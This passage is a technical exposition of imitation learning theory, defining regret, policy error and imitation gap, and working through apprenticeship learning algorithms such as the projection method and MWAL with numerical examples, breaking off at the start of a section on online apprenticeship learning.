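# Policy error and regret: how imitation learning is analysed when the reward function keeps changing

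## Regret, imitation gap and policy error: the definitions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Imitation learning is for tasks where nobody can write the reward down. The agent gets recordings of an expert doing the task and has to do about as well as the expert. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) lists robotics, autonomous navigation and the training of small language models on the outputs of larger ones as typical uses.

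Many imitation methods estimate the missing reward. In each round, the algorithm picks a new reward function that distinguishes the expert from the current learner, and the learner then improves its behaviour under that reward. This approach is called adversarial imitation learning. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analyse such methods in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*.

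Reinforcement learning theory usually measures a learner's performance by its regret, which is the total reward it has missed across all attempts compared with the best possible behaviour. Regret assumes a single reward function. Analyses of methods that change the reward every round instead use policy error, which has a similar formula. Because the two definitions differ, only some proofs about regret also work for policy error.

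### The decision process and the value of a policy

An episodic Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a number of steps $H$, transition probabilities and a reward function. Each episode starts in the same state $s_1$ and ends after $H$ steps. At step $h$ the agent sees the state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$, receives a reward $r_h(s_h,a_h)$ between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state $s_{h+1}$ with probability $P_h(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in every state at every step.

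The value of a policy is the total reward it collects in one episode, on average:

$$V^{\pi}_{r}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big].$$

The subscript $r$ matters because the reward will change from round to round while the environment stays the same. We write $V^{*}_{r}$ for the largest value that any policy reaches under $r$. One policy can attain this maximum from every state at once (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*), so we can speak of an optimal policy for $r$.

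The Q-function $Q^{\pi}_{h}(s,a)$ is the reward that the agent can expect from step $h$ onwards if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. For the optimal policy these numbers satisfy a recursion: the Q-value at step $h$ equals the immediate reward plus the expected best Q-value at the next step. The right-hand side of this recursion defines the Bellman operator,

$$(\mathcal{T}^{r}_{h}Q_{h+1})(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\max_{a'}Q_{h+1}(s',a')\big],$$

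and the Bellman error of an estimate $Q$ is the difference $Q_h-\mathcal{T}^{r}_{h}Q_{h+1}$. The optimal Q-function has Bellman error zero everywhere. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, prove an identity that explains why theorists care about it. Let $\pi_Q$ be the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value. Then

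$$\max_{a}Q_1(s_1,a)-V^{\pi_Q}_{r}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}^{\pi_Q}\big[Q_h(s_h,a_h)-(\mathcal{T}^{r}_{h}Q_{h+1})(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The estimate overstates the policy's value by the sum of the Bellman errors along that policy's own path. This identity holds for any reward, but the errors change with the reward because $\mathcal{T}^{r}_{h}$ depends on it. An estimate with no error under one reward therefore generally has errors under another.

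The state-action occupancy $d^{\pi}_{h}(s,a)$ is the probability that a policy $\pi$ finds itself in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there. Weighting each reward by this probability gives the value:

$$V^{\pi}_{r}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}_{h}(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)=\langle r,d^{\pi}\rangle.$$

Value is a sum of terms, each a reward times a probability, so it is linear in the reward for a fixed policy and linear in the occupancy for a fixed reward. It is not linear in the policy's action probabilities, because the probability of a path contains the product of those probabilities over its steps.

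Linearity also explains how imitation can succeed without knowledge of the true reward. The expert's expected return exceeds the learner's by $\langle r,d^{E}-d^{\pi}\rangle$, where $d^{E}$ is the expert's occupancy. If the two occupancies match, this difference is zero under every reward function, including the true one.

### Measuring the shortfall

An imitation algorithm of the kind described above runs for $K$ rounds. In round $k$ it selects an inferred reward $r_k$ from a reward class $\mathcal{R}$ and a policy $\pi_k$ for the learner. The expert is whatever policy $\pi^{E}$ produced the demonstrations, and it need not be optimal. The final judgement of the learner uses the true reward $r^{\rm true}$, which the algorithm never observes. Most analyses assume that $\mathcal{R}$ contains it. At the end the algorithm outputs a single policy $\hat\pi$. With $V^{E}_{r}$ for the expert's value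 under $r$, the main measures are these:

| Term | Formula | Reward | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | $\sum_{k}\big(V^{*}_{r}-V^{\pi_k}_{r}\big)$ | one fixed reward | best policy for that reward |
| Imitation gap | $V^{E}_{r^{\rm true}}-V^{\hat\pi}_{r^{\rm true}}$ | true reward | expert |
| Policy error | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\big(V^{E}_{r_k}-V^{\pi_k}_{r_k}\big)$ | inferred reward, new each round | expert |
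| Per-round optimality gap | $V^{*}_{r_k}-V^{\pi_k}_{r_k}$ | inferred reward, new each round | best policy for that round's reward |
| Apprenticeship regret | $\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\sum_{k}\big(V^{E}_{r}-V^{\pi_k}_{r}\big)$ | the single reward in the class that is worst for the learner | expert |

The comparator is the policy the learner is measured against. Regret and apprenticeship regret are sums over rounds, so they must be divided by $K$ before being compared with policy error.

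The imitation gap is what a user of the algorithm cares about. Viano and colleagues state the goal of imitation learning as an imitation gap of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Theorems then give two measures of the data needed to reach that accuracy. Expert sample complexity is the number of demonstrations, and interaction complexity is the number of episodes the learner has to play in the environment.

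Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) introduced apprenticeship regret in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*. They argue that the optimal policy is undefined when the reward is unknown, so the expert is the natural comparison. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, apprenticeship regret divided by $K$ is at least the average expert-learner gap under that reward. An upper bound on apprenticeship regret therefore also bounds the average gap for every reward in $\mathcal{R}$.

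### Why the output is a random draw

The algorithm produces $K$ policies and must return one. Xu and colleagues, and Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, both return a policy drawn uniformly at random from $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$. Under any reward chosen independently of the draw, the expected value of the returned policy is exactly the average of the $K$ values. A bound on the average over rounds therefore also applies to the returned policy in expectation, a step called online-to-batch conversion. Without further argument, the last policy has no such guarantee, because individual rounds can be bad even when the average error is small.

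For ordinary prediction problems with convex loss, Foster and Rakhlin use a simpler conversion that averages the predictors themselves. Averaging the action probabilities of policies can lower the expected reward. Suppose a task has two steps and gives a reward of 1 at the end if the second action repeats the first. A policy that always goes left and one that always goes right both get a reward of 1, and so does a random draw between them made once before the episode starts. A policy that averages their action probabilities chooses left or right with equal probability at each step, so its expected reward is one half. The random draw keeps the same policy for the whole episode, so its occupancy is the average of the two policies' occupancies. Since expected reward is linear in occupancy, the draw's expected reward is the average of theirs.

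### The decomposition

With this output rule, the imitation gap splits into two parts:

$$V^{E}_{r^{\rm true}}-V^{\hat\pi}_{r^{\rm true}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\big(V^{E}_{r^{\rm true}}-V^{\pi_k}_{r^{\rm true}}\big)-\big(V^{E}_{r_k}-V^{\pi_k}_{r_k}\big)\Big]}_{\text{reward error}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{E}_{r_k}-V^{\pi_k}_{r_k}\big)}_{\text{policy error}}.$$

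Since $\hat\pi$ is drawn uniformly from the learner's policies, its value is the average of their values, so the left-hand side equals $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(V^{E}_{r^{\rm true}}-V^{\pi_k}_{r^{\rm true}})$. Adding and subtracting the expert-learner gap under $r_k$ in each term gives the right-hand side.

This argument holds regardless of how the algorithm chose the rewards or the policies, how good the expert is, or whether $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward. Xu and colleagues call it a standard lemma of the field and point to earlier variants, including one by Shani and colleagues. It is useful because it separates reward error, which measures how badly the inferred rewards misestimate the gap between expert and learner, from policy error, which measures how well the learner performs under each inferred reward.

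### Two differences from regret

Right after the lemma, Xu and colleagues add that "this policy error differs from the concept of regret in RL", where the reward stays fixed. The formulas also differ in a way their remark doesn't mention, since policy error compares the learner with the expert, while regret compares it with the best policy.

With a fixed reward, the optimal policy stays the same, and if average regret tends to zero, the learner's average value approaches the optimal value. When the reward changes, the optimal policy can change too, so a policy that suits $r_k$ may be poor under $r_{k+1}$. What the learner knows about the transition probabilities is still valid after the change, but its Q-values are generally no longer correct.

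Every term of expected regret is at least zero, because no policy has a higher expected value than the optimal one. Regret computed from the rewards actually received can be negative, since a lucky learner can exceed the optimal expected value. Policy error compares the learner with the expert, who may not be optimal, so it can be negative if the learner does better.

This can happen even in a process with one state, one step and two actions. The expert goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. The true reward is 1 for left and 0 for right, and the reward class contains every function that assigns each action a number between 0 and 1. In round 1 the algorithm happens to infer the true reward, and the learner always goes left. The algorithm then looks for a reward that favours the expert over this learner. The expert sometimes goes right and the learner never does, so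 $r_2$ is 1 for right and 0 for left, and the learner switches to always going right.

| Quantity | Round 1 | Round 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert minus learner, inferred reward | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.5 (policy error) |
| Expert minus learner, true reward | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 (imitation gap) |
| Second row minus first row | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 (reward error) |
| Best value minus learner, inferred reward | 0 | 0 | 0 (per-round optimality gap) |
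| Best value minus learner, true reward | 0 | 1 | 0.5 (regret divided by 2) |

The learner outperforms the expert in both rounds under the inferred reward, but its imitation gap is still positive because the reward error of 0.8 outweighs the policy error of −0.5. A small or negative policy error is therefore not evidence of good imitation unless the reward error is also controlled. Returning the last policy would have given a gap of 0.8, compared with 0.3 for drawing one of the two policies at random. Apprenticeship regret is 0.6, twice the imitation gap, because no reward in the class separates the expert from the two policies more than the true reward does.

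The last row also shows how regret relates to imitation. Regret under the true reward is 1 over the two rounds. The learner's shortfall from the expert accounts for 0.6 of it, and the expert's own distance from the optimum, 0.2 per round, for the other 0.4. In general,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{*}_{r^{\rm true}}-V^{\pi_k}_{r^{\rm true}}\big)=K\big(V^{*}_{r^{\rm true}}-V^{E}_{r^{\rm true}}\big)+K\big(V^{E}_{r^{\rm true}}-V^{\hat\pi}_{r^{\rm true}}\big).$$

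A learner that perfectly imitates a mediocre expert has an imitation gap of zero and regret that grows in proportion to $K$. If the expert is optimal, the first term is zero and regret is $K$ times the imitation gap.

The per-round optimality gap links the two vocabularies. The expert's value under $r_k$ is at most $V^{*}_{r_k}$, so the average per-round optimality gap is an upper bound on policy error. Xu and colleagues begin their proof about policy error with this inequality. It brings back the optimal value as the comparator, which reinforcement learning theory has many tools for analysing, but the bound is loose by half a unit of reward in the example.

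### Two tools that carry over

The performance difference lemma expresses the difference between two policies' values through the single actions on which they differ. In the form that Viano and colleagues use for expert and learner, it reads

$$V^{E}_{r}-V^{\pi}_{r}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}_{h}}\Big[\sum_{a}\big(\pi^{E}_{h}(a\mid s)-\pi_{h}(a\mid s)\big)\,Q^{E}_{h}(s,a)\Big],$$

where $Q^{E}$ is the expert's Q-function under $r$ and the states come from the learner's own episodes. For the proof, Foster and Rakhlin build a chain of hybrid policies that follow the learner for the first few steps and the expert for the rest. Neighbours in the chain differ at a single step, the difference in their values is the corresponding term of the sum, and adding up the terms leaves only the two ends of the chain.

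Swapping the two policies gives a second version of the lemma, which uses states from the expert's episodes and the learner's Q-function. This version often suits imitation better, because the demonstrations supply the states and the learner can estimate its own Q-function under a reward that the algorithm has chosen. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) states the lemma for all pairs of policies and all reward functions, and names a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first references for it. Neither policy has to be optimal, and a proof can apply the lemma in each round with that round's reward. The lemma holds regardless of the two differences between regret and policy error.

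No-regret algorithms come from online learning, the study of repeated choices against losses that may follow no pattern. In round $k$, the algorithm picks an option $x_k$ and then sees a loss function $f_k$. After $K$ rounds, its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single option in hindsight, $\sum_k f_k(x_k)-\min_x\sum_k f_k(x)$. The algorithm is no-regret if its regret divided by $K$ tends to zero as $K$ grows, for any sequence of losses. When the options are policies and the losses come from a sequence of rewards, this regret is called hindsight regret, which is used again in the discussion of online apprenticeship learning.

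Always choosing the option that would have done best so far is not a no-regret strategy. Foster and Rakhlin give a sequence of alternating zeros and ones on which this strategy, choosing between two constant predictions, errs in every round, while the better constant errs in only about half. Mirror descent avoids this failure by staying close to its previous choice in each round. For convex losses, its regret over $K$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt{K}$, so its average regret per round shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{K}$.

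In adversarial imitation learning, the part of the algorithm that picks rewards is a natural place for such a method. Give a reward $r$ the loss $L_k(r)=V^{\pi_k}_{r}-V^{E}_{r}$ in round $k$, so that a low loss means a reward that favours the expert. Rearranging the definition of reward error gives

$$\text{reward error}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[L_k(r_k)-L_k(r^{\rm true})\big]\le\frac{1}{K}\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[L_k(r_k)-L_k(r)\big].$$

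The inequality requires the true reward to lie in $\mathcal{R}$. Its right-hand side is the average regret of the reward picker. Value is linear in the reward, so each loss is too, and standard no-regret methods apply whenever $\mathcal{R}$ is convex. In practice the algorithm estimates the losses from a limited number of demonstrations and episodes, which adds statistical error.

Policy error is harder to control because a policy that the algorithm has never tried may lead to states it has never visited, whereas it can evaluate any reward on trajectories it already has. The algorithm therefore has to explore the environment, and most of the differences between algorithms are in how they do this.

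### One word for several quantities

The literature uses "regret" for several of these measures, and similar formulas can use different comparators. Shani and colleagues write "apprenticeship learning regret" in their definition and "regret" in their main theorem. They use costs instead of rewards, so their formulas subtract the expert's cost from the learner's. The word "regret" fits because the distance from the expert is also the distance from the best solution of their worst-case problem. Their class contains every cost between 0 and 1, including the cost that is zero everywhere, under which expert and learner tie. The worst-case gap is therefore never negative, and the expert attains the minimum of zero. Li and colleagues write the same quantity simply as Regret($K$).

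*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) contains a "regret decomposition" into a reward-learning error and a policy-planning error. Unlike policy error, which it resembles, the policy-planning error compares the learner with the best policy for each round's reward, under an objective with an added regularisation term, and sums the gaps over rounds. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) also has a lemma titled "Regret Decomposition", but its analysis of imitation involves no sequence of inferred rewards. "Reward error" has a more consistent meaning. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) applies it to the first round's reward in the same sense as Xu and colleagues.

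From here on, "regret" with no qualifier means the total shortfall from the optimal policy under one fixed reward. "Apprenticeship regret" means the worst-case comparison with the expert, and "hindsight regret" means the comparison with the best single policy over a sequence of rewards. "Policy error" is always relative to the expert, whatever the original paper calls it.

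## Apprenticeship learning with known dynamics, with a worked example

Policy error is easiest to control when the algorithm knows the transition probabilities. It can then use planning to compute an optimal policy for any reward, which earns at least as much as the expert under that reward. Early work on imitation with a changing reward, called apprenticeship learning, assumed that the transition probabilities were known.

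Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving as a motivating example. A driver trades off speed, lane and distance from other cars. Abbeel and Ng say they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward for driving well. Listing what matters is much easier than weighting it, so they describe each state $s$ by $n$ known features $\phi(s)$, each between 0 and 1, and assume the true reward is a weighted sum $r_w(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$, with unknown weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

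Their episodes never end, and a reward that arrives $t$ steps into the future counts only $\gamma^t$ times, with $\gamma$ below 1. The total reward is then at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which takes the place of the episode length $H$. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted feature totals that it accumulates on average,

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big],\qquad V^{\pi}_{r_w}=w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

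These $n$ numbers replace the occupancy, and two policies can share them even if they visit different states. If the distance between $\mu(\pi)$ and the expert's $\mu_E$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the two policies' values differ by at most $\varepsilon$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This holds whatever the true weights are, so the algorithm doesn't have to find them.

### The projection algorithm

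Abbeel and Ng's simpler algorithm keeps a point $\bar\mu$, the feature expectations of a mixture, meaning a random draw, of the policies found so far. The first $\bar\mu$ comes from an arbitrary policy, and each round $k$ then has three steps:

1. Set the weights to $w_k=\mu_E-\bar\mu_{k-1}$, so that the reward favours the features in which the mixture falls behind the expert.
2. Plan an optimal policy $\pi_k$ for the reward $w_k\cdot\phi$ and compute $\mu(\pi_k)$.
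3. Move $\bar\mu$ to the point nearest $\mu_E$ on the line through $\bar\mu_{k-1}$ and $\mu(\pi_k)$.

The algorithm stops when $\bar\mu$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu_E$. A second version, the max-margin method, chooses the weights under which the expert beats every earlier policy by the widest margin. This is the same optimisation problem as in a support vector machine, so Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the inferred reward as a classifier that separates the expert from all the learner's policies so far.

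Planning is what guarantees progress. Since $\pi_k$ is optimal for $w_k$, we have $w_k\cdot\mu(\pi_k)\ge w_k\cdot\mu_E$, which means that round $k$ contributes at most zero to policy error. Seen from $\bar\mu_{k-1}$, the new policy lies at least as far along the direction $w_k$ as the expert does, so the line towards it passes closer to $\mu_E$. Abbeel and Ng show that while the distance is above $\varepsilon$, each round multiplies it by at most

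$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}}.$$

The distance starts at no more than $\sqrt{n}/(1-\gamma)$, so the number of rounds is at most

$$K=O\!\left(\frac{n}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{n}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right).$$

This bound limits the number of planning problems, because the algorithm solves one per round. It doesn't limit the number of demonstrations, which are used to estimate $\mu_E$. Abbeel and Ng prove that $\frac{2n}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2n}{\delta}$ expert trajectories are enough for accuracy $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Neither bound depends on the number of states.

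Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, recognised that the projection algorithm is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method of 1956. That method minimises a convex function over a convex set by solving a series of linear problems, each of which is a planning problem here. The standard analysis of Frank–Wolfe removes the logarithm from the bound. They also add "away steps", which reduce the probability of policies from earlier rounds that no longer help the mixture. The number of rounds then grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, but convergence can still be slow if the set of achievable feature expectations has an unfavourable geometry. In their tests on a 5-by-5 grid and a driving simulator, away steps brought the learner closer to the expert in the same number of rounds.

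The reward in this algorithm is the best choice against the mixture so far. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) accordingly classes Frank–Wolfe as follow-the-leader for the rewards combined with a best response for the policy. A best response is a choice that is optimal against the other side's current one. Follow-the-leader is not a no-regret method against arbitrary losses, so its success here needs an explanation. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, supplies one with a variant that takes the plain average of the $\mu(\pi_k)$ as $\bar\mu_k$. Expanding the square gives

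$$k^2\|\bar\mu_k-\mu_E\|^2=(k-1)^2\|\bar\mu_{k-1}-\mu_E\|^2-2(k-1)\,w_k\cdot\big(\mu(\pi_k)-\mu_E\big)+\|\mu(\pi_k)-\mu_E\|^2.$$

Planning makes the middle product nonnegative, so that term can only reduce the right-hand side. The last term is at most $n/(1-\gamma)^2$. Summing over $K$ rounds gives $\|\bar\mu_K-\mu_E\|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{n/K}$. Because the learner always responds with an optimal policy, the losses that make follow-the-leader fail cannot arise.

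Matching features can produce a bad policy if the expert is bad. Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced all five. The collision feature averaged 0.117 in the reckless demonstration and 0.133 under the learned policy. These tests had no specified true reward, so Abbeel and Ng could not measure an imitation gap and compared feature expectations instead.

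### Multiplicative weights and the game against the reward

In Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), the learner chooses a mixture of policies $\psi$ and an opponent chooses the weights. The weights are now non-negative and sum to 1, and the features lie between −1 and 1. The designer has to give each feature the right sign, so that more of it is never worse. The value of the game is the learner's best guaranteed lead over the expert,

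$$v^*=\max_{\psi}\min_{w}\,w\cdot\big(\mu(\psi)-\mu_E\big).$$

The value $v^*$ is never negative, because by von Neumann's minimax theorem it stays the same if the opponent commits to the weights first, and the learner, who would then know the reward, can always do at least as well as the expert.

Writing the game out as a matrix is hopeless, since it has a column for every deterministic policy. Syed and Schapire's algorithm, called MWAL for "multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning", stores only one weight per feature. All weights start equal. In round $k$ the algorithm rescales them to sum to 1, plans an optimal policy $\pi_k$ for the resulting reward, and computes its feature expectations. It then multiplies weight $i$ by $\beta^{g_i}$, where

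$$g_i=\frac{(1-\gamma)\big(\mu_i(\pi_k)-\mu_{E,i}\big)+2}{4},\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{2\ln n/K}}.$$

The formula for $g_i$ rescales the learner's lead on feature $i$ to the range from 0 to 1. Because $\beta$ is below 1, features where the learner is ahead lose weight relative to those where it is behind. After $K$ rounds, the algorithm returns one of its policies, drawn uniformly at random.

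Syed and Schapire's theorem guarantees a value of at least $V^{E}+v^*-\varepsilon$ under the true reward, with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that

$$K\ge\frac{9\ln n}{2(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}$$

and that the expert has supplied at least $\frac{2}{(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$ trajectories. Here $\varepsilon'$ is $\varepsilon/3$ if planning is exact and there are no other approximation errors. Going from 100 features to 10,000 doubles the number of rounds, whereas the leading factor in the projection algorithm's bound grows a hundredfold. The saving in demonstrations is probably not specific to MWAL, since Syed and Schapire believe that their analysis of that part also applies to the projection algorithm.

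The proof splits neatly along the decomposition of the imitation gap into reward error and policy error. Write $r_k$ for the reward with weights $w_k$. Planning makes $\pi_k$ the best policy for $r_k$, so its lead over the expert is the maximum of $w_k\cdot(\mu(\psi)-\mu_E)$ over all mixtures. No choice of weights can push that maximum below $v^*$. Hence

$$V^{E}_{r_k}-V^{\pi_k}_{r_k}\le -v^*\le 0\quad\text{in every round},$$

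and policy error, as the average of these terms, is at most $-v^*$. Everything that can go wrong is in the reward error, which is no larger than the average regret of the reward player, the part of the algorithm that sets the weights. For losses between 0 and 1, Syed bounds this average by $\sqrt{2\ln n/K}+\ln n/K$. Undoing the scaling in $g_i$ gives, for a known $\mu_E$,

$$V^{E}_{r^{\rm true}}-V^{\psi}_{r^{\rm true}}\le\frac{4}{1-\gamma}\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2\ln n}{K}}+\tfrac{\ln n}{K}\Big)-v^*.$$

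The proof in Syed's thesis has $1/(1-\gamma)$ where the definition of $g_i$ gives $4/(1-\gamma)$, so the published constant of 9/2 looks too small. Multiplying it by 16 repairs the proof without changing how $K$ depends on $n$, $\varepsilon$ or $\gamma$.

The policy side of this proof needs no learning theory, because the planner is given the reward before it chooses a policy. Syed points out that a player who moves second and best-responds has average regret (hindsight regret, in the terms used here) of at most zero. If the planner is only accurate to within $\varepsilon_P$, policy error is at most $\varepsilon_P-v^*$, and the final bound worsens by the same $\varepsilon_P$. The drawback is the computation required. As Shani and colleagues point out, both algorithms have to solve a whole decision process in every round, and with unknown dynamics the planner has no exact model to work from.

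When $v^*$ is positive, MWAL beats the expert under every reward in the class. Syed and Schapire tested this on a simulated three-lane highway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. The projection algorithm matched that rate exactly, while MWAL drove equally fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly, aimed for other cars and left the road on purpose. MWAL learned to drive at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road, while the projection algorithm reproduced the expert's 2.23 collisions and 8 excursions off the road per second.

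The improvement comes from the signs of the features, not from the demonstrations. When Syed and Schapire removed the expert by setting $\mu_E$ to zero, MWAL learned the same safe medium-speed driving. A designer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can include it twice, once with each sign. Syed proves that an optimal strategy must then match the expert on that feature. If every feature is included this way, $v^*$ is zero and MWAL goes back to copying the expert.

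Both algorithms return a mixture of policies, which can be awkward to use because the policies drawn from it may behave very differently. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* shows how to get a single policy from MWAL by planning with a linear program. The program gives each policy's occupancy, and the combined policy averages the action probabilities in each state, weighting each policy by how often it reaches that state. In the earlier two-step task, where the second action has to repeat the first, only the always-left policy reaches the state that follows a left turn. It therefore gets all the weight there, and the combined policy earns the full reward, unlike naive averaging.

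### A two-action example

A single decision with two actions, $a$ and $b$, illustrates all these quantities. The expert plays $a$ with probability 3/4 and $b$ otherwise. Each reward in the class, written $(x,1-x)$, assigns $x$ to $a$ and $1-x$ to $b$, with $x$ between 0 and 1. This is an instance of Syed and Schapire's game with two features, one for each action, and its value $v^*$ is zero.

The expert earns $\tfrac14+\tfrac{x}{2}$ on average. The learner knows the current reward and best-responds, so it plays $a$ when $x$ is at least one half and $b$ otherwise. The reward player then takes a gradient step of size 0.1, a simple form of mirror descent, to reduce the learner's value minus the expert's. After the learner plays $a$, this difference is $\tfrac{x}{2}-\tfrac14$, with slope $\tfrac12$, so $x$ falls by 0.05. After the learner plays $b$, the difference is $\tfrac34-\tfrac{3x}{2}$,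 with slope $-\tfrac32$, so $x$ rises by 0.15. Starting from 0.6, $x$ returns to 0.6 after four rounds and the cycle repeats.

| Round | $x$ | Learner plays | Expert's value | Learner's value | Expert minus learner, inferred reward | Expert minus learner, true reward (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | $a$ | 0.550 | 0.60 | −0.050 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.55 | $a$ | 0.525 | 0.55 | −0.025 | −0.25 |
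| 3 | 0.50 | $a$ | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.45 | $b$ | 0.475 | 0.55 | −0.075 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.525 | $a$ in 3 of 4 | 0.5125 | 0.55 | −0.0375 (policy error) | 0 (imitation gap) |

Policy error is −0.0375 and the imitation gap is zero, so reward error is +0.0375. The gap is also zero under every other reward in the class, because a random draw from the four policies plays $a$ with probability 3/4, as the expert does. No single round's policy has a zero gap under every reward, because the learner never plays a mixed strategy.

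The per-round optimality gap is always zero because the learner best-responds in every round. The best single action over the four rewards is $a$, which earns 0.525 on average. The learner averages 0.55, so its hindsight regret averages −0.025. Policy error is even lower because the expert earns less than it would by always playing $a$.

The reward error of 0.0375 is entirely due to the step size. For gradient descent over a full cycle, the reward player's average regret equals half the step size times the mean squared slope, here $0.05\times0.75$. With steps of 0.01, the rewards eventually cycle through 0.51, 0.505, 0.5 and 0.495, and both errors shrink to a tenth. The imitation gap over a cycle is zero with either step size, but the smaller step changes how far the learner outperforms the expert under rewards chosen to make the learner look bad.

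The learner matches an imperfect expert, so its regret keeps growing, by an average of 0.25 per episode under the true reward (1, 0). A learner that always plays $a$ has no regret under that reward, but it does not imitate the expert.

| Learner | True reward | Imitation gap | Regret per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles through $a,a,a,b$ | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cycles through $a,a,a,b$ | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.75 |
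| Always plays $a$ | (1, 0) | −0.25 | 0 |
| Always plays $a$ | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 1 |

If the true reward is (1, 0), the learner that always plays $a$ does better than the other learner and beats the expert by 0.25. If the true reward is (0, 1), it falls short of the expert by 0.25. An imitation algorithm cannot distinguish these two cases. Apprenticeship regret takes the worst case, so it grows by 0.25 an episode for the learner that always plays $a$ and is zero after every full cycle for the other learner.

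### When the reward player fails

A learner that plays best responses to the wrong rewards can still do worse than the expert. Suppose the expert always plays $a$, the true reward is (1, 0), and the reward player always chooses (0, 1). The learner plays $b$ in every round, which is optimal for the reward it has been given. Under that reward, the learner earns 1 and the expert earns 0, so policy error is −1, the lowest value it can take here. Under the true reward, the learner earns 0 and the expert earns 1, so the imitation gap is 1. Reward error is 2, which is also the reward player's average regret, since choosing (1, 0) would have lowered its loss from 1 to −1 in every round.

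A reward player that changes the reward can also fail if it reacts only to the learner's latest policy. Take the expert who plays $a$ three quarters of the time. After the learner plays $a$, the reward that most favours the expert is (0, 1), so the learner plays $b$ next. The most favourable reward is then (1, 0), and the learner returns to $a$. This cycle repeats forever, so the learner plays $a$ half the time and the imitation gap under (1, 0) stays at 0.25. A reward player that reacts to the average of all past policies, roughly as the projection algorithm's does, switches to (0, 1) only when the share of $a$ exceeds 3/4. That share then stays within $1/k$ of the expert's after $k$ rounds.

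Gradient steps also resolve the stuck case. If the expert always plays $a$ and the reward player starts at (0, 1), each round in which the learner plays $b$ raises $x$ by 0.2. After three rounds $x$ is 0.6, and the learner switches to $a$. It now matches the expert, so the slope is zero and neither player changes again. The three rounds of playing $b$ add $3/K$ to the average imitation gap.

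## Online apprenticeship learning: treating the inferred rewards as an adversary

MWAL keeps policy error at or below zero by planning an exact best response in every round, which requires the transition probabilities. Online apprenticeship learning (OAL), the algorithm of Shani and colleagues, needs neither the transition probabilities nor a full planning run. In each episode it takes one small step to improve the policy and one to adjust the reward, and it estimates the transitions from the learner's experience so far. The resulting policy is usually not optimal for the current reward, so the MWAL argument does not apply, and OAL's analysis instead uses results about decision processes in which an adversary controls the rewards.

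### One step for the policy, one step for the reward

Shani and colleagues write OAL with costs between 0 and 1. The version below replaces each cost $c$ with the reward $1-c$. There are $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, and the reward class contains every function with values between 0 and 1. From $N$ demonstrations, the algorithm estimates the expert's occupancy $\hat d^{E}$ by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state at each step.

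In episode $k$ the learner plays $\pi_k$. The algorithm then evaluates this policy under the current reward $r_k$, working backwards from the last step:

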